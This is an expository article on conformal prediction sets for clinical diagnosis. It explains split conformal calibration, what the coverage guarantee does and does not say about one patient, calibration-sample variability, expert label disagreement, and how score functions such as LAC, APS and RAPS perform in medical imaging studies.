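# Conformal Prediction Sets in Clinical Diagnosis and How Clinicians Use Them

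## How a set of plausible diagnoses is computed

A conformal prediction set is a list of diagnoses that a computer produces for one patient, using a procedure that includes the correct diagnosis for a share of patients the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. The list may contain one diagnosis, several, every candidate or none. Conformal prediction works with any model that can give each diagnosis a number. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed it between 1996 and 1999, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021). In 2002, Vovk and Gammerman, with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou, added split conformal prediction, which needs less computation and is the version most people now use.

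Physicians already make lists of this kind, called differential diagnoses, of conditions that could each explain a patient's findings. Symptoms such as chest pain or fatigue seldom point to one disease, so the doctor starts with several candidates and shortens the list as the history, examination and test results come in. According to *Conceptualization of category-oriented likelihood ratio*, most physicians consider three to five candidates at a time, focusing on common conditions, those that do the most harm if untreated, and those that respond best to treatment. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, the protocol for a trial in emergency departments, cites research finding that misdiagnosis occurred most often when the physician had not considered the correct diagnosis.

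The differential can also be a probability distribution, as in *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*. Each candidate diagnosis has a probability, and each new finding raises some probabilities and lowers others. A machine-learning classifier produces such a distribution all at once. Given a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, a neural network outputs one number for each diagnosis it has learned, and a final step called the softmax converts these numbers into positive values that add up to 1.

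A list built by adding diagnoses from the likeliest down until their softmax scores total 0.90 would contain the true diagnosis about 90% of the time if the scores were true probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that this fails in practice because the softmax output is only a rough guess at the probability and may be badly overfitted to the training data. Scores are calibrated when they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 70% and 80% on fifty days of a year. The forecasts are about right if it rains on 38 of those days, but untrustworthy if it rains on only 20. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, note from earlier work that modern neural networks do not produce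 calibrated softmax scores by themselves. The scores also add up to 1 whatever the photograph shows, so if a lesion is of a kind absent from the training data, the full probability is still spread over the wrong diagnoses.

Conformal prediction uses the network and its scores unchanged. It measures how low the score for the correct diagnosis tends to fall in patients whose diagnosis is known, then sets the minimum score a diagnosis needs to be included in a new patient's set based on this.

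### Split conformal prediction, step by step

1. Set aside n calibration cases, that is, patients with a known diagnosis whose data played no part in training the model.
2. Run the model on each of them and compute a score: 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. A score near 0 means the model put almost all its weight on the right answer, and a score near 1 means it gave the right answer almost none.
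3. Choose the error rate α, the share of misses you accept (α = 0.10 asks for 90% coverage, coverage being the share of patients whose set contains the correct diagnosis). Sort the calibration scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new patient, compute 1 minus the probability for every candidate diagnosis, and put into the set each one that scores no higher than the threshold.

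The whole procedure takes a few lines of code. Angelopoulos and Bates give 500 as a typical number of calibration cases, and *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* used about that many for a model that classifies skin lesions. The score in step 2 is the basic one and appears in much of the clinical literature, for instance in *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, a study of coronary artery disease. Other scores fit into the same four steps and give sets of different sizes.

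The calibration cases must be new to the model because a model does better on cases it was trained on. Scores from training cases would be too low, which would make the threshold too low, and the sets would miss the correct diagnosis more often than α allows. Full conformal prediction, the original method, avoids this by retraining the model for each candidate diagnosis of each new patient, with the patient added to the training data under that diagnosis. Every case can then be used for both training and calibration, but for a large neural network this takes more computation than most can manage, whereas the split version trains the model only once.

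In an invented example, a classifier covers four skin conditions: melanoma, naevus (an ordinary mole), keratosis (a rough, scaly growth) and basal cell carcinoma. There are 19 calibration cases and α is 0.10. Since (19+1) × 0.90 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.72, a diagnosis enters the set when 1 minus its probability is at most 0.72, that is, when its probability is at least 0.28.

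| Patient | Probabilities from the model | Scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | melanoma 0.55, naevus 0.30, keratosis 0.15 | 0.45, 0.70, 0.85 | melanoma, naevus |
| B | naevus 0.93, the other three share 0.07 | 0.07, the others 0.93 or more | naevus |
| C | 0.27, 0.26, 0.24, 0.23 | 0.73, 0.74, 0.76, 0.77 | empty |

Patient A's set contains two diagnoses, one of them dangerous, which gives the doctor a reason to take a biopsy. Patient B's set contains only one. No patient's set can contain all four diagnoses, because four probabilities of at least 0.28 would add up to more than 1.

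Patient C's set is empty because the model spread its probability so evenly that no diagnosis reached the level that the true diagnosis reached in 18 of the 19 calibration cases. The empty set is not a malfunction, and it does not mean that the patient is healthy. An empty set always counts as a miss, so some users add the most likely diagnosis back in, which can only raise coverage. Empty sets become common when the model's accuracy exceeds the coverage the user asked for. If the top diagnosis is right in 95% of patients and α is 0.10, sets that always contained the top diagnosis would cover at least 95%, so the procedure can bring coverage down to about 90% only by leaving some sets empty. A smaller α makes sense for such a model.

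### Why the correct diagnosis gets in often enough

The proof relies on step 4 testing every candidate, which includes the true diagnosis even though nobody knows yet which one that is. The true diagnosis enters the set exactly when its score is no higher than the threshold, which is the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores. If the new patient is the same sort of patient as the calibration cases, the true diagnosis's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when ranked with the calibration scores. It is no higher than the threshold if it takes one of the first 18 positions, so the set has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of containing the true diagnosis.

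For any n the same reasoning gives a chance of k/(n+1), where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Since k is at least (n+1)(1−α), the chance is at least 1−α, as promised. Ties between scores can only push it up, provided the rule admits a label that scores exactly the threshold. (Cresswell and colleagues write the rule with a strict "less than", which makes a difference only when there are ties.)

The formula uses n+1 because the new patient also takes a place in the ranking. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the 90th smallest score would give 89.1% coverage (90/101), so the formula picks the 91st, which gives 90.1%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that when no scores are tied, coverage is exactly k/(n+1), which is never more than 1/(n+1) above the target. With 500 calibration cases, that limit is about 0.2 percentage points.

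With very few calibration cases, k can exceed n, so there is no k-th smallest score. By convention, the threshold is then infinite, and every patient gets the full list of diagnoses. Excluding any diagnosis requires at least 9 calibration cases at α = 0.10, 19 at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01. At these minimums, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration sample.

This guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all patients and all the calibration samples that could have been drawn. It does not guarantee coverage for any particular group of patients or for an individual patient.

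Many clinical papers use an equivalent rule based on conformal p-values. The p-value of a candidate diagnosis is the number of calibration cases that score at least as high, plus 1, divided by n+1. The set contains every diagnosis with a p-value above α. For patient A's naevus, at least two calibration scores (the 18th and the 19th) are higher than 0.70, so the p-value is at least 3/20 = 0.15 and naevus stays in. At most one calibration score reaches 0.85, so keratosis has a p-value of at most 2/20 = 0.10 and drops out. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) describes an early diagnostic application in which Papadopoulos and colleagues used such p-values. A neural network chose among nine causes of severe abdominal pain, using 33 symptoms recorded for 6,387 hospital patients. Vazquez and Facelli found only 14 clinical applications in an April 2021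 search, and complain that researchers did most of that work without input from practising clinicians.

### The one assumption

The proof assumes only that the new patient's score is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking. This is true if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but exchangeability doesn't require independence. For example, if a hospital draws patients at random from a closed register without drawing anyone twice, each draw depends on the earlier ones because they change who remains. Every order is still equally likely, so the proof holds.

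In a clinic the assumption can fail in obvious ways, for example when the calibration cases come from one hospital and the new patient from another. It can also fail less visibly, when several cases come from the same patient. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* predicted from hospital visits whether a patient had multiple sclerosis, and calibrated on 5,771 visits by 720 patients, about eight visits each. Visits by the same person resemble one another, so strictly one may shuffle patients but not individual visits. Even so, the observed error rate on the test data followed the chosen α closely. The sets contained one label (right or wrong), several labels or none, in proportions that changed with α.

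Statisticians call the method distribution-free because its guarantee holds for any number of calibration cases and doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve, or that the model is right. It does assume that the data are exchangeable. The guarantee holds even for bad models. Angelopoulos and Bates consider a score that is pure random noise, which produces sets of randomly selected labels, large enough to reach the target coverage. With the four skin conditions and α = 0.10, these sets contain 3.6 labels on average, which makes them valid but useless. The information in a set comes from the model, and a better model produces smaller sets.

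Even with a decent model, a diagnosis is "plausible" here only in the sense that its probability clears a threshold set by the calibration cases, whether or not any clinician would consider it. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* tested three conformal methods on three neural networks and compared the sets with the labels that several experts had given to the same cervical cell images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often contained unlikely ones as well.

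### Probabilities, fixed-length lists and models that abstain

A prediction set is one of several ways to tell a doctor that a model's prediction is uncertain. Bellotti and Zhao imagine a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. A basic classifier outputs "B", a probabilistic one outputs "B, 75%", and a conformal predictor at the 95% level outputs B and D. The doctor can then order the test that distinguishes between them.

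The 75% is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about three quarters of the patients who get that number for B do have B. Calibrated probabilities also show how the candidates compare, and the set omits this information. In the skin example, melanoma, at 0.55, and naevus, at 0.30, appear in the set without any ranking. But a probability for the leading diagnosis alone does not show the doctor which alternatives remain or where to stop listing them, which the set determines by a rule with a known error rate. A hospital can show both the set and the probabilities.

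A top-k list shows a fixed number of the most likely labels, say three, for every patient. Users can estimate its coverage afterwards from calibration cases, but they cannot set it to 90% beforehand, and the length of the list does not indicate whether the case is hard. Patient B would get two unnecessary diagnoses with a combined probability of less than 0.07. Conformal sets can be considerably shorter. On photographs of everyday objects, Cresswell and colleagues measured 95.0% coverage for lists of three, against 94.1% for conformal sets (built with a more elaborate score) that averaged 1.68 labels.

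An abstaining model gives its top diagnosis when its confidence passes a cutoff and otherwise returns "I don't know". Its guarantee applies to accuracy among the patients who get an answer, for example 95%, and does not limit how many get none, whereas conformal coverage counts every patient. An undecided conformal predictor returns a longer list, which may still rule something out. Raising the threshold in step 4 can only add labels to a set, so coverage never falls as the threshold rises. Accuracy among the answered cases may rise or fall as the cutoff rises, so Angelopoulos and Bates choose the cutoff by a separate procedure, whose guarantee holds only with high probability over the calibration sample.

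## What the coverage guarantee says, and what it does not say about one patient

A doctor who receives a set from a method with 95% coverage will probably read the figure as a statement about her particular patient. Specialists also write this way. In the four-disease example, Bellotti and Zhao explain the set {B, D} as meaning that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". At 90% coverage, the reasoning behind this reading is as follows.

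1. The procedure produces sets that contain the correct label for at least 90% of patients, averaged over all the calibration samples a hospital could have drawn.
2. This hospital drew one such sample, so its system covers at least 90% of its patients.
3. This patient is one of them, so her set has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct label.
4. The correct label is the disease she has, so there is at least a 90% chance that her disease is in the set.

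The ranking proof establishes only the first statement. The second depends on the hospital's calibration sample not being unlucky, the third on nothing known about the patient changing her odds, and the fourth on the calibration labels being correct.

### One patient among many

Patient C's empty set in the skin example is a counterexample to the third statement. It cannot contain the correct diagnosis, yet the system that produced it may well cover 90% of patients. If 5% of patients get an empty set, the other sets have to contain the correct diagnosis about 94.7% of the time for overall coverage to reach 90%.

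The 90% figure applies to a patient about whom you know only that she comes from the same population. Across all such patients, about 90% of the sets contain the correct diagnosis. Once you look at the set, the photograph or the patient's age, the relevant figure is the coverage among patients who share those features, which may be higher or lower. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), people overlook this variation when they describe the guarantee as applying to a specific prediction set. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) makes the same point about medical prognosis, where coverage is averaged over a population of hypothetical patients and the quality of an individual prediction depends more on the underlying model.

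As a partial check, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend grouping the test cases by the size of their prediction sets, computing the coverage in each group and reporting the lowest. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, one network with the basic score covered 89% of cases overall, but only 83% in its worst size group. At an error rate of 0.20, the lowest group coverage was zero because the empty sets, which cannot contain the correct diagnosis, formed their own group.

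Average coverage limits how many patients can face a high risk of a miss. If a hospital's true coverage is 90%, at most one patient in five can have a 50% chance of a miss, since those patients alone would account for the entire 10% miss rate. But the guarantee can't be used to identify those patients, and no method can ensure 90% coverage for every individual without further assumptions about the data.

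### One calibration sample among many

In the skin example, 19 calibration cases gave a threshold of 0.72. The system's real coverage from then on is the fixed share of the hospital's future patients whose true diagnosis scores 0.72 or less. A different 19 patients would have given a different threshold and a different coverage. Only the average coverage over all such samples is guaranteed to be at least 90%.

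The scatter around that average does not depend on the model or the disease. Each calibration score can be replaced with its percentile in the whole patient population, so that a score higher than 70% of patients' scores becomes 0.70. If no scores are tied, each percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The system's coverage is the percentile of the threshold, so it behaves like the 18th smallest of 19 random numbers between 0 and 1. Its average is 18/20, but it can easily be 0.82 or 0.96.

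Its distribution is called Beta(18, 2). For other sample sizes it is Beta(n+1−l, l), where l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋ (the brackets mean "round down") is also the number of calibration cases that score at or above the threshold. Vovk published this result in 2012. It needs independent draws, which is slightly more than exchangeability, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give the variance as α(1−α)/(n+2). The marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains, and its lower tail shows how often a hospital will draw a bad sample. For α = 0.10 the distribution gives these figures:

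| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Coverage to ask for, to be 95% sure of getting at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 points | 20% | not possible |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% | 96.0% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% | 93.5% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | under 0.1% | 92.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | practically zero | 91.5% |

Every later patient gets the same threshold, so an unlucky calibration sample affects all of them until someone recalibrates. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, also derived the exact distribution of coverage among the next m patients, which is useful for audits. A hospital with 500 calibration cases that checks its next 100 patients should expect about 90 covered, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so finding 85 would not indicate a problem.

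Marques also calculated how many calibration cases a user needs for a 90% chance that long-run coverage is close to a 90% target. Coverage within 5 percentage points of the target requires 90 cases, within 1 point requires 2,429, and within half a point requires 9,733. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 cases enough for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object that people often cite the guarantee as if the size of the calibration sample did not matter. The guarantee averages over calibration samples, as if a hospital collected new calibration cases before each round of use. In practice, a hospital calibrates once, or rarely, and then applies the system to many patients.

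One experiment used microscope images of colon tissue, which a model sorted into nine types, two of them associated with colorectal cancer. After training the model on 10,000 images, the researchers repeatedly calibrated it for 90% coverage on separate samples of 10, 50 or 200 images. Average coverage met the target at every sample size, but 19% of the samples of 10 gave coverage below 85%, a shortfall that disappeared only with samples of 200. The 19% is close to the Beta distribution's prediction for 10 cases, which is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. The experiment therefore illustrates a theorem that holds for any classifier, and the problem is serious with 10 calibration cases but negligible with 500.

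Some clinical projects have to work with very few cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives rare conditions in MRI and tissue images as examples. It also mentions a debate about whether a large labelled sample, where one exists, would be better used to improve the classifier.

Kladny and colleagues recommend a guarantee, also from Vovk's 2012 paper, that takes the single calibration sample into account. For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the resulting system covers at least 1−α−ε of patients with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration sample. Here δ is the probability of at most ⌊α(n+1)−1⌋ successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability α+ε. For n = 10, α = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, that is the probability of no successes in ten trials at 0.15, or 19.7% again. A hospital with ten calibration cases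 could therefore be only about 80% sure that its system covers at least 85% of patients.

You can also choose the confidence you want and raise the target coverage to reach it, as in the last column of the table. To be 95% sure of covering at least 90% of patients, a hospital with 500 calibration cases would use the 462nd smallest score as its threshold instead of the 451st, which makes the sets somewhat larger. With fewer than 29 cases, even the largest score is too low a threshold, and the only way to be 95% sure is to list every diagnosis for every patient. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) likewise adjusts the threshold so that the guarantee remains informative for small samples.

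Kladny and colleagues think calibration-conditional guarantees become useful only with very large samples. That seems too pessimistic for coverage alone, since with 200 calibration cases the target coverage needs to be raised by only 3.5 percentage points. Both versions of the guarantee still average over patients, though *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) extends the two-parameter approach to coverage conditional on a given patient's data.

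### Misreadings in medical papers

*Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, lists four misconceptions that she kept finding in papers on medical uses. The first is that conformal prediction provides individualised uncertainty. Her example is *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, a 2023 commentary in *Nature Medicine* by Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues.

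Developers tune diagnostic models for accuracy across a population, which does not give a clinician a reliable answer when a patient asks "Are you sure?". The probability a model reports, such as 95% that a headache is a migraine, may not be trustworthy either. In their commentary, Banerji and colleagues propose replacing the single diagnosis with a shortlist. A long list would prompt the clinician to gather more information, and a short one would give some confidence. They also want to give serious conditions extra weight, so that these appear on the list even when they are less likely.

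Hullman accepts using uncertainty to decide when to bring in a human expert, but she objects to the claim that conformal prediction turns a population-level notion of uncertainty into a rigorous assessment "for each individual". She writes that relaxed versions of individual coverage exist, but no truly personalised one. The two sides can partly be reconciled, because the list is personal in the sense that it depends on the patient's own data, while the 95% coverage rate applies to the population. The commentary also says that the technique compares a new patient with a group of similar patients whose outcomes are known, but the basic method uses one threshold from all the calibration cases, similar or not. Many of the same researchers kept the word "personalized" when they returned to the subject in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (2025).

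A reader asked Hullman about a person whose set contains both "disease" and "no disease" at a 10% error rate. Could one say that the model cannot classify this person at the desired level of confidence? She thought that was fine, as long as nobody takes it to mean that we know the person's true probability of disease.

The nonconformity score measures how badly a candidate label fits according to the model. Some papers wrongly describe it as measuring how strange a new patient is, but a model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of image, so the score may not reveal that the patients have changed. Newer methods can keep their coverage when the data shift, but the user has to specify which kinds of shift to protect against, although some papers suggest that no extra assumptions are needed. The simplest version of conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over patients,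 and sceptics dismiss the whole method for this reason, but other versions guarantee coverage within chosen groups or for each diagnosis.

### When experts disagree about the correct label

The fourth statement in the inference depends on where the calibration labels came from. The proof holds for any labels, so the guarantee applies to the labels as recorded. A biopsy can settle some skin diagnoses, but Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, note that invasive and expensive tests are usually not feasible, so researchers use the experts' majority opinion instead. This discards the experts' disagreement, which further opinions often would not resolve.

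Their main experiment used photographs of skin conditions, with 1,949 cases and 419 possible conditions. For each case, several dermatologists ranked the conditions they thought plausible. The researchers gave a condition 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on, then scaled the totals to add up to 1. Suppose two dermatologists rank eczema first and psoriasis second, and a third does the reverse. Eczema gets 56% of the weight and psoriasis 44%. The usual procedure records only "eczema", so a set containing only eczema counts as a complete success, although eczema has 56% of the weight.

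Stutz and colleagues aimed for 73% coverage, to match the classifier's top-three accuracy. They calibrated the prediction sets on the label with the most weight in the experts' opinions. The sets met the target for that label but covered only 62% of the experts' weighted opinion, and they sometimes left out conditions that experts had named, including melanoma.

Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws several labels at random for each calibration case, in proportion to the experts' weights, and computes the threshold from all of them. With ten draws per case, coverage of expert opinion rose to 73%, and the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The larger sets reflect the dermatologists' uncertainty more accurately but leave the doctor with more conditions to rule out.

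The proven guarantee is weaker than this result. Repeated draws from one case are not exchangeable with a new patient, so the proof guarantees only 1−2α coverage, which is 46% here. A variant that sets aside part of the calibration data guarantees almost 1−α, and *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) reaches 1−α by replacing p-values with a related statistic. These guarantees are still relative to the experts' judgments. In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026), the annotators' behaviour flattened the differences between ambiguous images, and coverage may have fallen short for that reason despite the new method.

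The cervical study used a stricter test, whether a set matches the list of labels that experts gave. Four experts each labelled 438 image tiles from cervical smears taken in rural Kenya as normal, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion or artefact. Their agreement was only fair (Fleiss' kappa was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). At a 95% target, the sets contained the majority label for 89% to 98% of tiles, depending on the network and the conformal method, but matched the experts' list exactly for only 18% to 34%. With the method and network that gave the largest sets, 37% of the labels in an average set were ones that no expert had chosen.

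The lowest coverage, 89%, is too far below 95% to be explained by an unlucky sample of 1,441 calibration tiles. A likelier cause is that the test tiles came from different smears and included more high-grade lesions, 9% compared with under 4% of the calibration tiles.

The poor match with the experts' lists doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers only whether the set contains the one reference label. Matching the lists is also a demanding standard, since a single stray label from one of four experts changes the list that the set has to reproduce. But a clinician who sees three labels may reasonably assume that each is a serious possibility, and *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* warns that the presence of the correct label can make the others look more credible than they are. The researchers calibrated the sets on the majority label alone, so the threshold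 did not reflect which other labels the experts considered possible.

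## Score functions and the size of the sets

The ranking proof works for any score, so a developer can replace 1 minus the probability with another formula and keep the coverage guarantee. The formula affects how large the sets are and which patients get the large ones. Ideally, a patient who is easy to diagnose gets one diagnosis and a harder one gets several, so the doctor can judge from the size of the set how difficult the case is.

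### Three scores for the same patient

The basic score, 1 minus the probability, is called LAC (least ambiguous classifier), a name from work by Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) notes that LAC gives the smallest valid sets if the model's probabilities are accurate. Adding a diagnosis to a set increases its size by one and raises coverage by that diagnosis's probability. The smallest sets with 90% coverage therefore come from taking the most probable diagnoses first across all patients, which amounts to using one probability cutoff for everyone.

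Adaptive prediction sets, or APS, which Romano and colleagues proposed in 2020, use a running total. The score of a diagnosis is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the likelier ones, so the set extends down the model's ranking until the total passes the threshold. In 2021 Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues added a penalty for low-ranked diagnoses and called the result regularised adaptive prediction sets, or RAPS. For a diagnosis at rank r, with the probabilities sorted from the highest, p₁, downwards, the scores are:

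- LAC: 1 − pᵣ
- APS: p₁ + p₂ + … + pᵣ
- RAPS: the APS score + λ × max(0, r − k), where k is the number of diagnoses exempt from the penalty and λ is its size

Suppose a model chooses among five causes of acute breathlessness. Four in five patients are easy cases, in which the model gives one cause a probability of 0.97 and splits the remaining 0.03 equally among the other four. The other fifth of patients have the probabilities in the table below. The example assumes that the probabilities are correct, that the calibration sample is very large, and that α = 0.10, k = 2 and λ = 0.10.

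| Diagnosis | Probability | LAC score | APS score | RAPS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Pneumonia | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Flare-up of chronic lung disease | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| Asthma | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Threshold | | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Prediction set | | first two | first four | first three |

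Each threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative share of patients reaches 90%. Under LAC, the true diagnosis scores 0.03 in 77.6% of all patients (the easy ones whose top diagnosis is right), 0.60 in another 8% and 0.75 in another 5%. These shares add up to 90.6%, so the threshold is 0.75. Under APS and RAPS, the easy patients' correct top diagnoses all score 0.97, and the total passes 90% only at that score, so the threshold is 0.97.

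| Score | Coverage, easy patients | Coverage, hard patients | Overall coverage | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 97% | 65% | 90.6% | 1.2 |
| APS | 97% | 92% | 96.0% | 1.6 |
| RAPS | 97% | 80% | 93.6% | 1.4 |

LAC meets the target with the smallest sets by covering easy patients more often than required and hard patients much less often. For a hard patient, it lists two diagnoses, with a 35% chance that the right one is missing, including a 12% chance that the patient has a clot that isn't listed. APS lists the clot, but it also lists almost every other diagnosis.

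APS overshoots partly because scores bunch at 0.97. The original version avoids this by counting only a random fraction of the candidate's own probability. If the model's probabilities are correct, this randomised score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for every patient, easy or hard, so a threshold of 0.90 covers exactly 90% of each group. The mean set size in the example is then 1.5. But the random draw leaves 7% of the easy patients with an empty set, and two identical patients can get different sets, which would be hard to explain in a clinic. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) describes a version without the random draw that always keeps the top diagnosis.

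Real models have inaccurate probabilities and often many more labels. When hundreds of candidate conditions each have a small probability, an APS set may need to include many of them before the total reaches the threshold. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) reports that APS covers subgroups of the data better than LAC but produces large sets, and *LATA* (2026) describes the same trade-off for medical models that combine images and text. RAPS falls between APS and LAC, depending on k and λ. The developer has to choose these settings using labelled cases separate from the calibration cases, because tuning on the calibration cases would break exchangeability. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) reports that, with suitable settings, RAPS always gives smaller sets than a top-k list with the same coverage.

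### Measuring the sets

Researchers usually report the mean set size, the share of patients whose set contains exactly one label, and the coverage among patients with sets of similar size. The last measure shows whether sets for harder cases are large enough to keep coverage near the target. A common summary is the largest gap between any group's coverage and the target, with sets grouped by size (0–1, 2–3, 4–10, 11–100 and above 100).

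Mean set size, the share of one-label sets, and coverage grouped by set size can all mislead. Empty sets lower the mean size, so a method can look efficient because it returns nothing for many patients. A one-label set may contain the wrong label. The grouping puts empty sets together with one-label sets, which hides the fact that empty sets never contain the true label.

Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, ran into each of these problems. They trained a network to recognise 11 organs in abdominal CT images, asked for 90% coverage and tested on 17,778 images:

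| Method | Coverage | Mean set size | One-label sets | Empty sets | Lowest coverage in a size group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 80.5% | 0.82 | 82.0% | 18.0% | 80.5% |
| RAPS, tuned for small sets | 93.2% | 1.00 | 99.9% | 0% | 60.0% |
| RAPS, tuned for even coverage | 95.7% | 1.09 | 93.0% | 0% | 94.3% |

LAC has the smallest sets here only because nearly a fifth are empty. Its coverage also falls well short of the guarantee. Neither the choice of score nor an unlucky calibration sample can explain this shortfall. More likely, the test images differed from the calibration images or the code contained an error. The researchers also took their calibration images from the validation data they had used to decide when to stop training, so these images were not entirely new to the model.

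Octadion and colleagues stress the 60% coverage as a hidden danger of tuning RAPS for small sets. That figure comes from the only ten images that got more than one label, and four of their sets missed the correct organ. The method missed the correct organ for about 1,200 images in total, nearly all of which had one-label sets. The network's top label was right for 93.2% of images, so one label per image already exceeded the 90% target and longer sets weren't needed to reach it.

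Their alternative chooses λ to make coverage as even as possible across the size groups. In the sensitivity tests it always chose λ = 0, which turns RAPS back into APS. This cut the misses to about 760 by giving 1,244 images more than one label, which is a reasonable trade-off. The researchers write that the 90% then "applies to every patient", but they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that no method can guarantee even coverage across size groups without further assumptions. The images were only 28 pixels wide before enlargement, so some of the ambiguity may come from the low resolution.

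### Benchmarks on retinas, tissue and chest X-rays

*Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (Huang and Razavian, 2026) examined whether a better model or better-calibrated probabilities lead to smaller prediction sets. The study used foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on millions of images, some medical and some general. The nine test datasets covered retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays, with between 2 and 32 labels each. For each dataset, Huang and Razavian trained only a final classification layer, then built sets with LAC and repeated the analysis with RAPS.

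Recalibration often improved the probabilities. On a dataset of nine colorectal tissue types, a model pre-trained on everyday images had an average gap of 19.9 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by one number before the softmax, reduced the gap to 8.2 points but did not make the prediction sets smaller.

For tasks with two labels, temperature scaling does not change the LAC sets. It moves every probability closer to or further from one half but keeps them in the same order, and conformal prediction depends only on the order of the scores. With more labels, the order can change across patients, but recalibration still gives the model no new information about the image.

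Accuracy matters more. On the colorectal tissue, the model pre-trained on everyday images was right 69% of the time, and UNI, a pathology model, was right 87% of the time. Huang and Razavian say that the specialised models for tissue and X-rays gave much smaller sets than the others, while the specialised retinal model helped only slightly. But they present the set sizes as curves, and in the captions they report no clear trend by type of pre-training. The safest reading is that more accurate models tend to give smaller sets and that medical pre-training helps when it makes a model more accurate. Several of the retinal datasets use severity grades, whose order these scores ignore; the section on severity grades covers ordinal scores.

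*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), the largest retinal benchmark, compares conformal sets with uncalibrated ones. It draws on more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets and covers screening for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, each with two labels, healthy and diseased. At a 90% coverage target, the uncalibrated sets contained the correct label for between 0% and 37% of photographs, depending on the model and disease. After conformal calibration, coverage was between 86% and 95%.

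The contrast is striking partly because the raw sets are a poor comparison. A rule that lists a label only when its probability reaches 0.90 would produce figures like these, since a model that rarely gives probabilities that high would leave most of its sets empty. The worst raw coverage, at most 0.2%, came from a model whose training objective tends to keep its probabilities low. Giving only the top label would have done much better. With a general-purpose model, that label was wrong for 14.5% of glaucoma photographs and 24.5% of diabetic retinopathy photographs, after the researchers set aside the 10% of photographs with the least confident predictions.

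The spread in coverage from 86% to 95% is consistent with a working method. Both extremes came from glaucoma, which had fewer than 900 test images, and the researchers used a fifth of each test pool for calibration. With samples that small, coverage varies by a few points by chance. But Jebeli and colleagues did not evaluate set size, and even random scores would reach 90% coverage by including an average of 1.8 of the two labels in each set. The benchmark therefore shows that calibration works across diseases and models, but not how often a doctor would get a useful answer.

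### Shrinking sets with altered copies of the image

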